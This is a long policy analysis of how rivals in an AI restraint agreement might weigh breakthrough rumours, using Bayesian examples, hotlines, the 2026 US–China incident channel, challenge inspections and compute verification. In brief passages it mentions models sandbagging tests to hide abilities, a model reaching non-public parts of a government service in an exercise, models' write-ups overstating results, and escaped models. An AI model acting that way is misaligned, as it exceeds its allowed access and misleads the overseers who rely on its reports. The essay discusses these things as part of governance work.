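Suppose that before hearing the engineer's story, A's chief executive thinks there is a 5% chance B has made a breakthrough. Suppose also that sources like the engineer report a breakthrough 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there is none. In 1,000 such situations, B would have made a breakthrough in 50, and the source would report 40 of them. In the other 950, the source would raise 190 false alarms. Only 40 of the 230 reports, or about 17%, would be true.

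Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04/0.23 = 17%.

Odds make it easier to add evidence. The odds start at 5 to 95, and each independent report multiplies the first number by 0.8/0.2 = 4. One report makes the odds 20 to 95. A second makes them 80 to 95, a probability of 46%. But a second report that only repeats the first adds nothing, because it would have appeared whether or not B had made a breakthrough.

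| What A has heard | Chance of a real breakthrough |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| One report | 17% |
| One report, while an equally good source looked and found nothing | 5% |
| Two reports, the second copied from the first | 17% |
| Two reports, with an even chance that the second is a copy | 24% |
| Two independent reports | 46% |
| Three independent reports | 77% |

A large company or an intelligence service listens to many sources, and it can easily mislead itself by noticing only those that report a breakthrough. If A has ten independent sources of this quality, there is an 89% chance that at least one will report a breakthrough when there is none. Learning only that at least one source has reported a breakthrough would therefore raise A's estimate from 5% to less than 6%. A also has to count the sources that could have known about a breakthrough but reported nothing.

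The conclusion depends on the prior as much as on the evidence. A single report raises a prior of 1% to 4%, and a prior of 20% to 50%. Two participants can therefore read the same report honestly and disagree, much as British and American analysts disagreed about Soviet missiles. The prior should also change as AI improves. A claim that AI had solved famous problems deserved more doubt in October 2025 than it would a year later.

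### How sure A has to be

A can make two mistakes. It can respond to a breakthrough that never happened, at a cost F, or it can fail to respond in time to a real one, at a cost L. Both are extra losses, measured against what A would have suffered had it chosen correctly. If the chance of a real breakthrough is p, responding has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and holding back has an expected cost of pL. Responding is better once pL is larger than (1 − p)F, so the threshold is

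p* = F / (F + L).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, A should act when the probability is above 50%. If acting too late is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and one report, which puts the probability at 17%, would be enough to act on.

Gan's payoffs give a much higher threshold. If A restarts because of a false alarm and B follows, A's payoff falls by 1.5, from 2.5 to 1.0. If A fails to respond to a real breakout, it gets 0.6 instead of 1.0, a loss of only 0.4. The threshold is therefore 1.5/1.9, or 79%, and even three independent reports fall just short of it. It is this high because Gan's race is so dangerous that joining it is only slightly better than losing it. A government that expects to survive a race but not to recover from a rival's lead would set a far lower threshold. Much of the disagreement over how to treat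 a rumour is therefore about how bad it would be to lose.

How strong the evidence must be also depends on the response. Restarting a data centre over a false report could wreck the agreement, while asking B for an explanation would do little harm, so A can reasonably ask on evidence far too weak to justify a restart.

If acting too late is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for leaving falls below 5%, and A's prior alone justifies leaving. No rule for judging evidence would then keep A in the agreement. The agreement would have to reduce the harm of acting late or give A better grounds for a low prior.

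### When waiting is worth the delay

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and acting too late does 9. After one report, A puts the probability of a breakthrough at 17%, above its threshold of 10%, so it would respond if it had to choose now. Suppose it could instead wait for a second independent source, and respond only if that source agreed.

Of the 230 cases in which the first source raises the alarm, 190 are false, so responding at once produces a total loss of 190. If A waits, the second source wrongly confirms 38 of the false alarms, for a loss of 38, and misses 8 of the 40 real breakthroughs, for a loss of 8 × 9 = 72. A responds correctly but late to the other 32. If each delay produces a loss of d, the total loss from waiting is 110 + 32d. Waiting is better if d is below 2.5, or about 28% of the full loss from acting too late.

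How long A can wait depends on how the harm builds up. In Gan's model, a response works equally well until the response window closes, so waiting within the window doesn't make it less effective. If the harm instead grew evenly, A could wait a little over three months if it built up over 12 months, or 40 hours if it built up over the six days of a very fast takeoff.

Waiting helps only if A might receive evidence that would change its mind. If three more newspapers repeated the engineer's story, A would lose time and its estimate would stay at 17%. A source with its own access to B's data centre could raise the estimate to 46% or bring it back down to 5%.

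### Rules an agreement could contain

A participant under pressure can easily adjust its estimates to justify what it already wants to do. An agreement can reduce this temptation by fixing some of the rules before any report arrives. Existing proposals leave most of these rules unspecified. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the AI Futures Project's Plan A has no real decision procedure. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, regulators in the two countries disagree about the danger, and their presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The paper adds that radar can show both sides that nuclear missiles are in the air, whereas the warning of dangerous AI may come from a panel of experts who are notorious for disagreeing.

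The planners replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loose arrangement with open research would be better than the current situation. They would welcome a better mechanism. Their defence is fair for a plan that makes nearly all research visible, but a weaker agreement, under which participants often have to rely on rumours, needs firmer rules.

One such rule would be a common scale for evidence:

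| Grade | What participants have | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour | One source, or several that trace back to one | Private questions |
| Corroborated | Two sources with separate access to the facts, or one source and a declared indicator | A formal demand for an explanation or an inspection |
| Documented | Records or measurements that experts from both sides can examine | Mild, reversible countermeasures |
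| Confirmed | A successful test by outside experts, or an admission | Severe countermeasures, or new limits for everyone |

Participants should grade each claim in a report separately. American agencies were sure that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty but never agreed on its purpose. Similarly, A might have documents showing that B ran a large training job but only a rumour about what the resulting model can do. A single grade for the whole report could make the rumour seem better supported than it is.

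The scale bars participants from leaving the limits because of a single source. In the 1,000 situations above, A would respond to 190 false alarms if it acted on every report from one source. Requiring a second independent source cuts that to 38, but A then responds to only 32 of the 50 real breakthroughs instead of 40. Participants would have to count how many separate origins a report has, rather than how many outlets carry it. Reuters had two sources for the Q* letter, but both could have heard of it from the same colleague.

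Counting sources is a crude substitute for judging their quality. A single measurement that is right 99% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, would raise A's estimate from 5% to 84%, well above what two engineers' reports would produce. Lone witnesses are also sometimes right. The defector Vladimir Pasechnik provided much better evidence about Soviet germ weapons than years of American accusations had. So the ban should cover testimony but exempt evidence that the other side's experts can check, and it should never stop a participant from asking questions.

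Participants can agree in advance on declared indicators, which are signs that would probably accompany a real breakthrough. For self-improving AI, these might include a company moving chips from customers to internal research, or a jump in its scores on agreed tests of AI research. Declared indicators are useful mainly because their absence is also evidence. Fears of a bomber gap faded when analysts looked for the planes in units and factories and didn't find them. Participants could also tell each other how much of their research AI already does. Then a leaked claim that a company's models "write most of the code" wouldn't alarm a rival that had known it for months.

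However, a cheater would know this list and could spread its computing across ordinary-looking jobs or make a model fail the tests on purpose. A new algorithm might also set off none of the indicators. The absence of these signs should therefore lower A's estimate only to the extent that a cheater would have struggled to hide them.

Some reports will be deliberate lies, which cause false alarms and also make true reports harder to believe. They might come from an outsider who wants the agreement to collapse or a participant who wants an excuse to leave it. Suppose the liar can produce a report in half of the cases where a source would otherwise have stayed silent. Reports then appear in 90% of cases where the breakthrough is real and 60% of cases where it isn't, and a single report raises A's estimate from 5% to only 7%.

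An agreement could require a participant that knowingly plants a false report to pay for the investigation and lose the right to use the breakthrough exception for some years. The less likely investigators are to trace a planted report, the larger the penalty must be. If they can trace one in four, it must be more than four times what the planter would gain from the lie. The penalty should apply only to deliberate falsehoods, because punishing honest mistakes would stop engineers from giving warnings that participants need. It can't be applied to outsiders who plant reports, so participants can only check where those reports came from and discount them.

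### What if the evidence is secret?

Governments may refuse to share the information these rules require. A's best evidence may come from a spy or from access to B's computers, and revealing it could expose the spy or end the access. Few people know about a new training method, so even a summary might identify the engineer who talked. Companies may also want to protect a source who works for the rival or avoid explaining how they got a document. Describing the suspected method can also spread it, as the Navier–Stokes rumour suggests.

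A can partly solve this by sharing its claim without the source. It can tell B which data centre it suspects, and during which weeks, without explaining why. The accusation alone doesn't prove anything, but the detail makes it harder to evade and lets an innocent participant refute it. By contrast, American secrecy about the 9M729 missile let Russia say that it didn't know what it was supposed to answer.

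Secret intelligence can also tell people where to look for evidence they can share. Once inspectors had seen the Natanz plant, the case against Iran no longer depended on an opposition group's word. Physical tests could provide shareable evidence for some claims about AI. Where they can't, A might let a few outside experts examine its evidence in confidence and report only a grade. This would be hard for rivals to accept, because A would have to trust the experts to protect its source and B would have to trust their grade without seeing the evidence.

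If a participant won't show its evidence to anyone, the agreement can treat its claim as a rumour. The participant then has to decide whether protecting its source matters more than getting the response it wants. This will sometimes delay a participant that is right, but if secret evidence counted in full, any participant could leave whenever it liked by claiming to have some. A government that is certain enough may leave anyway, but it would do so without the agreement's permission, and its claim to have a secret source wouldn't by itself free the others to drop their own limits.

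## Hotlines and incident channels

A's chief executive could call B and ask whether the engineer's story is true before he weighs it any further. A crisis channel is a line that two rivals set up in advance for this kind of call, with agreed people at each end. B can deny the story or explain it, perhaps by saying that the engineer worked on a model the agreement allows. B can also use the channel to tell A about something that would look alarming from outside, before any rumour starts.

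A doesn't have to believe anything its rival says over the channel. A channel helps most when two honest rivals have misunderstood each other, and least when one of them is lying.

### The Moscow–Washington link

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. At the end of the crisis, Moscow read its reply on the radio because that was quicker. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to install a direct link, which opened that August. It carried typed text rather than speech, and each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think. Operators sent test messages every hour to check that the link worked.

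Leaders first used it in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. In one of the most useful messages, Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

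Two days later, Kosygin warned that Moscow might take military action if Israel didn't stop its advance in Syria. Johnson sent a calm reply, but he evidently didn't expect a typed message to be enough, because he also moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast, where the Soviet ships following it would notice. The fighting stopped that day, but Israel had already taken the Golan Heights, so it is hard to tell how much the exchange contributed.

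### Rules for captains, and routine notices

American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other in the 1960s. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to stay clear of the other navy's formations, avoid simulating attacks, signal their intentions when manoeuvring close by, and announce dangerous exercises several days ahead. Officers from the two navies also met each year to review incidents.

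John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents between the US and Soviet navies had become much rarer since the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The agreement didn't limit how many ships either side had, so neither navy lost much by complying, and neither wanted collisions. The yearly reviews also meant that officers already knew their counterparts when something went wrong. AI developers could hold similar reviews, but they would first need to agree on rules of conduct to review, which they haven't done.

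In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, staffed around the clock. The staff send notices in a fixed format, and leaders don't use the centers to negotiate. A 1988 agreement requires each side to announce its long-range ballistic missile launches at least 24 hours ahead. Under New START, a later treaty on nuclear weapons, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023. Russia then suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending the notices it required, but said it would continue to announce missile launches.

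In 2013 the two governments extended the link between the centres to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to accuse Russia of interfering in the American election and warn it against doing so. Russia kept denying that it had interfered, and the channel provided no way to settle the question.

### Unanswered calls and a lost letter

A channel also fails if nobody answers. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and landed there without permission. American officials called their Chinese counterparts for hours without an answer. The usual explanation is that Chinese officials wouldn't speak until their leaders had settled on a position. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and its defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak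 to China's defence minister. China refused the call and later said that the United States hadn't created the right atmosphere for one.

China had also suspended several military channels in August 2022 to protest the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan. Washington tends to think of a hotline as safety equipment that rivals need most when relations are bad, while Beijing has often treated contact as a benefit it can withdraw at those times. If Beijing treated an AI channel the same way, the channel would probably fail just when a breakthrough report arrived.

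In January 1995, Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. It had properly notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never got from the Russian office that received it to the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile fired from a submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated his nuclear briefcase. Analysts still argue about how dangerous the episode was. A government notified of a training run would likewise have to tell the intelligence analysts who might otherwise report the run as a breakout.

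### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then none for two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume them (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Trump and Xi approved a channel at their Washington summit that week. They signed no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), so the channel depends on two separate public statements.

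ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese government called it an AI dialogue, put the next exchange "in November 2026", and described a channel for "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two governments may mean the same thing. The different wording could still cause trouble if an incident involved an ordinary model and one side argued that the channel was only for the most advanced ones.

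In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. They would also set up a direct channel for promptly alerting each other to serious incidents involving their own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The plan includes no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

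A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) listed what neither government had explained in public:

- **Who staffs it.** In Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests a reason for it. China treated the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, whereas Washington wanted to manage specific risks.
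- **What triggers a message.** "Serious" could mean deaths, damage across a border, or a model that has escaped its developer's control. In June 2026 an OpenAI model in an internal exercise got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, it isn't clear whether Washington would have had to call.
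- **What follows.** Neither side has promised to acknowledge an alert, answer questions or hold off from retaliating while the other investigates. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists EconoTimes cites, fears that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Wu reported that the governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum could help if an AI incident looked like a military attack, but it would connect officers who may know little about training runs.

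### Did the November dialogue take place?

Neither government had given a date for a separate session by 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. By early December, neither appeared to have announced that one had taken place or published any result from it. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count that meeting as the promised exchange.

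The leaders did discuss AI there. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. BigGo Finance is the only outlet to report that they agreed on "minimum guardrails". It also says Trump told reporters they had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. These reports don't establish who would answer a call on the channel. On 23 November the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, was still planning to discuss how the two countries were moving forward with the channel, according to its notice for *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

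Specialists had modest hopes for the November meeting. At a Brookings discussion in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wanted it to turn the talks into a regular dialogue and produce some way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought both were feasible, as China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported. Chan suggested "selective sharing", in which each side would begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Even sharing known information can be useful. The yearly naval reviews also dealt largely with events that both sides already knew about, and they gave officers practice in talking to each other.

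### A breakthrough isn't an incident

Neither government's statement mentions breakthroughs. A model that escapes and attacks a foreign hospital is clearly an incident, but one that does most of the design work on its successor isn't, as long as it does what its developers want. Bessent also described a channel through which each country reports on its own models. After a rumour, A needs to be able to ask about B's models, but nothing he said gives either side a right to ask or a duty to answer.

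The broader dialogue could cover breakthroughs, since it is about the risks and benefits of AI and Bessent said it was meant to prevent misunderstanding. But officials can use it only when it meets. One extra sentence could extend the channel by letting either government ask about a report that the other has made a major advance, and requiring a reply within, say, 48 hours.

Governments would have good reasons to resist this. Each would have to discuss its best companies' secrets with its main rival. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control isn't a suitable framework for AI at this stage, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. A truthful answer could also do damage. A rumour was enough to start OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, and official confirmation that a new training method works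 would be a much stronger reason to search for it. The duty to answer should therefore cover whether B is still within the agreed limits, and not what its researchers have discovered. That would help under a compute cap, but much less under an agreement that limits capability or research, where the discovery may itself be the violation.

### Why a denial is worth so little

Suppose B says it is holding to the limit. If that's true, B wants A to hold to it as well. If B is secretly racing, it wants this even more, because A's restraint makes cheating worthwhile. B will therefore say the same thing in either case, and A learns nothing from it. Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that even in games like the stag hunt, where both players would rather cooperate,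 a promise to cooperate may carry no information.

People often do better than this argument predicts. In experiments published in 1992, Russell Cooper and other economists had students play a stag hunt. Most chose the safe option when they couldn't communicate, but most cooperated when both players could announce their plans first. The students were playing for small sums and had little reason to deceive each other, so this is weak evidence about rivals who expect a decisive lead. But it suggests that talk can reduce one danger of a rumour, that A races only because it expects B to panic. If B calls to say "we've heard it too, and we aren't changing anything", that may reassure an honest A that wants a reason to stay in the agreement.

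### What makes a message believable

A learns something from B's message if B would be less willing to send it when cheating than when honest. The clearest example is an offer of access to the suspected site, which risks exposing some trade secrets if B is honest but the whole project if B is cheating.

After the engineer's report, A put the chance of a breakthrough at 40 in 230, or about 17%. Suppose the rumour is that B is training a forbidden model, and that an innocent B would offer access 90% of the time and a guilty one only 20% of the time, hoping to hide the evidence. The offer alone would lower A's estimate to 4%, before any inspector arrived. If innocent companies guard their secrets more closely and offer access only half the time, both an offer and a refusal tell A less:

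| B's response | If B is innocent | If B is guilty | A's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the report | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Offers access | 90% | 20% | 4% |
| Refuses access | 10% | 80% | 63% |
| Offers access, when secrecy matters more | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| Refuses access, when secrecy matters more | 50% | 80% | 25% |

Protecting an innocent participant's secrets during a visit therefore makes both answers more informative. A deadline for replies makes silence more informative too. China's silence in 2001 and 2023 revealed little because its officials often didn't answer. But if participants normally reply within a day, a missed reply becomes a warning.

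B can also announce large training runs before they begin, giving the site, the start date and a rough amount of compute, much as the nuclear powers announce missile tests. Because B sends the notice before any rumour, it can't be an excuse invented afterwards. The notice also commits B to details that A can compare with satellite images or electricity use. A then needs to worry only about busy data centres that B didn't announce. B could still cheat by announcing a permitted run and training something else, and a better algorithm may not need a large run.

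A record of true reports helps too. Suppose A thinks it equally likely that B is candid and reports every incident, or evasive and reports only half of them. If A later learns of five incidents from other sources and finds that B had reported all five, the chance that B is candid rises from 50% to 97%. But B could report small failures faithfully so that A believes it when it lies about something decisive. The record shows how B behaves when little is at stake, so A should rely on it less when a lie could win B a permanent lead.

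Some messages are credible because they embarrass the sender. If B reports that its model broke into a foreign network, A has little reason to think B invented the story. An incident channel is therefore more useful for accidents than for breakthrough reports, which B will usually answer with a self-serving denial. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that governments could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. But a government that had attacked on purpose would have good reason to blame its model, so a claim that an attack was accidental may not be credible either.

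### A line between companies

American developers could start from the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But a member that hears a rumour about another still needs a contact who is obliged to answer its questions.

The Navier–Stokes episode shows how badly informal contact can work. Buckmaster and a mathematician at OpenAI were in touch before the agents had finished, but Buckmaster had no duty to explain further, and his contact had no authority over what OpenAI did in the meantime.

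A company channel would need a person on duty at each end who understands the research and can reach the chief executive within hours. Questions should be in writing and narrow enough that the answers can be checked. For example, a company could ask, "Is any training run above the limit under way at any of your sites?" A question like "Are you close to self-improving AI?" invites an evasive reply, since the answer depends on what "close" means. A neutral office could pass messages on, keep a log and keep the questions confidential, because a leak that one company had asked about a breakthrough could start another rumour. Companies would have to keep prices, customers and product plans out of these exchanges, partly because competition law limits what rivals may discuss.

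A hotline between an American and a Chinese company would probably also need both governments' permission. China's ministries of commerce and science have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control list, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). If the proposal is adopted, an engineer might need a licence to explain how a suspicious model works. Two American companies could more easily penalise lying, by signing a contract that imposes heavy damages for a false answer and requires the chief executive to sign each reply personally. That would deter a company that expects to be around to pay, but not one that thinks it is about to win the race for good.

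## Inspections and neutral technical bodies

A rival's signed denial is worth more if the other participant can send someone to check it. In a challenge inspection, one participant demands a short-notice visit to a site it suspects. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for these inspections, but no government has ever requested one.

### From request to report

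Suppose a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspects another of making nerve agent at an undeclared factory. It sends an inspection request to the treaty's secretariat in The Hague, naming the site and explaining which rule it thinks the other government has broken, and why. The accused government has no right to refuse. Only the treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, and only if three quarters of its members (31) agree within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. The accuser and the accused don't vote.

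At least 12 hours before the inspectors land, the host learns which site they want to see. It then has 36 hours to bring them there, and if it disputes the boundary that the accuser drew, negotiations can take another 72 hours. Meanwhile, it must record the vehicles leaving the site. A host that uses all the time allowed can keep the inspectors out for five days. Once inside, they have 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.

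The host can protect its secrets through what the convention calls managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. It can also ask the inspectors to pick a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.

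The inspectors deliver a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning and a final one within 30 days of finishing the inspection. The council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay for the inspection.

### Why nobody has asked for one

Governments have had occasions to request challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States has accused Iran and Russia of breaking the convention without demanding an inspection of either. In April 2018, a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people and injured more than 500. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examined how a government might request an inspection there, and still called the process "uncharted territory" more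 than two decades after the treaty took effect.

A request for an inspection is a formal accusation, and the accuser may lose the argument. The accuser has to give reasons, which may expose a spy, and the accused can retaliate by demanding a visit to one of the accuser's own sites. If a guilty host uses its five days to clean up, the inspectors may find nothing and appear to clear the host. After almost thirty years of disuse, the first request would also look like a crisis in itself. Members have milder options, such as asking for a clarification, and in Syria the secretariat sent fact-finding missions to look into reported attacks.

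How much A learns from an inspection that finds nothing depends on how likely inspectors were to detect a real breakthrough. After the engineer's report, A put the chance of a breakthrough at 17%. If inspectors would find proof of a real breakthrough 70% of the time and never find it wrongly, finding nothing would lower A's estimate to 6%. If the rival had five days to clean up and this cut the detection rate to 20%, finding nothing would lower the estimate only to 14%, and A would have lost a good deal of goodwill while learning very little.

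Routine visits would avoid much of this. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year without making an accusation. A restraint agreement could give each participant, say, six short-notice visits a year and encourage it to use them all. A could then visit the data centre the engineer described without revealing that it had heard the engineer's story.

### Who can stop an inspection

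Other agreements make inspections harder to start or slower to carry out:

| Agreement | Who asks | What it takes to go ahead | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member | Nothing, unless 31 of 41 council members vote to stop it | Access within five days of the host learning the site |
| Nuclear test ban treaty (1996, not yet in force) | Any member | 30 of 51 council members vote for it | Council decides within 96 hours |
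| IAEA special inspection | The agency itself | The host's consent in practice, though the board can find it in breach for refusing | None fixed |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | The agency | Iran's agreement, or five votes on an eight-member commission | Access within 24 days |

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection when it thinks a country's declarations leave too much unexplained, but it has rarely done so, and North Korea's refusal in 1993 led to a crisis. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal allowed up to 24 days to resolve a dispute over access to a suspected site, with 14 for the agency and Iran to reach an arrangement, seven for the deal's joint commission to decide and three for Iran to comply. Critics said this gave a cheater time to hide the evidence. Defenders answered that traces of uranium can remain in a building for years. That is a good answer for uranium, but it wouldn't help an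 inspector looking for software.

Voting rules written for large treaties also work badly between two rivals. The council in MIRI's draft treaty would start with only the United States and China as members. If inspections needed majority approval, the accused country could block every request against it. If the council followed the Chemical Weapons Convention and excluded both the accuser and the accused, nobody would be left to vote. A two-country agreement therefore needs inspections that go ahead automatically and someone outside the two governments to decide whether a request is abusive.

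### What inspectors would look for

A challenge inspection with five days' warning suits a suspected data centre that B never declared, because nobody can quietly move 50,000 chips in that time. But a technician can delete a model in minutes or send a copy abroad overnight, so at declared sites, people or instruments need to be in place before the rumour starts.

Inspectors also need to know which claim they are testing. When an engineer says that B's models do most of the design work on their successors, she could mean that B has used more compute than it declared, that it has a model with a particular ability, or that AI is speeding up its research. Any of these could be true without the others.

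### Has B used more compute than it declared?

Compute is the easiest of the three to check, because AI chips are physical objects made in a few factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, since a cheater could spread one training run across many small sites. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared centre and install cameras to check that none leave.

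Inspectors need to know what B's chips are used for as well as how many there are. B could keep a register of every job, and inspectors could re-run a sample in a data centre that both sides trust to see whether the results match. They could also limit the connections between chips. For instance, a group of 128 could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, which is enough to answer users' questions but not to exchange the updates that a large training run needs. Inspectors can check these links without reading any code. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for missing technology.

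Some companies might accept a limit on the share of compute they spend on improving their models. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% of compute goes to serving customers. Each company would log its jobs by type, model, user and chip-hours. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version has too many loopholes to verify a slowdown, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be enough to tell whether a company had slowed down. But for a company with a million Nvidia H100 chips, a 6% error is equivalent to 60,000 chips. If each performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would complete 10^26 operations in seven weeks.

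*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's December disclosure, reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's 2025 law uses the same figure to define a frontier model. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that every cluster big enough to exploit them would be monitored. If a leading model needs less compute than people thought, an unmonitored cluster becomes dangerous sooner. Another user replied that the strongest Claude models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

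That correction doesn't remove the worry. *How to Catch a GPU* couldn't fully rule out a hidden site with 100,000 H100s, which could complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The people running it would still need Anthropic's methods and data, which are a large part of why the models were so cheap to train.

MIRI's ban is less exposed because it starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times lower. The 16 H100s that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility would need about five years to reach that limit. But if the cost of training a model of a given ability kept falling fourfold a year, the rate Amodei guessed in 2025, a run just under the limit could match a 10^26 FLOP model from 2026 a little over three years later. This possibility is a strong reason for the treaty's limits on research.

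### Does B's model have a particular ability?

An inspector can test an ability directly if B hands over the right model. Secure hardware could show that the tested model has the same code and parameters as the one in use, without revealing either. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined government, and thought the science of testing models was still young. Testing may also be falling behind the models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are getting better at the skills used in AI research and harder to measure.

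*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. An engineer who read only those write-ups could raise a false alarm in good faith, so an inspector should ignore them and re-run the experiments.

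The test covered only one technique, and the result doesn't rule out that models speed up research in other ways, by writing code or running experiments that people have designed. The test also becomes outdated quickly. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human technique, so nobody can say how much they discovered themselves. A neutral body would need a supply of unpublished discoveries to test against, and its participants would have to trust it to keep those discoveries secret.

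Developers have proposed using pretraining loss, a measurement that is harder to exaggerate. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's record and suggested that laboratories commit to limits based partly on loss, crossing each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's record in reply, though he sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. B could therefore stay within a loss limit while making its model much better at AI research.

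### Is AI speeding up B's research?

There has now been a real attempt to check this claim. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining Anthropic. The company gave it scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

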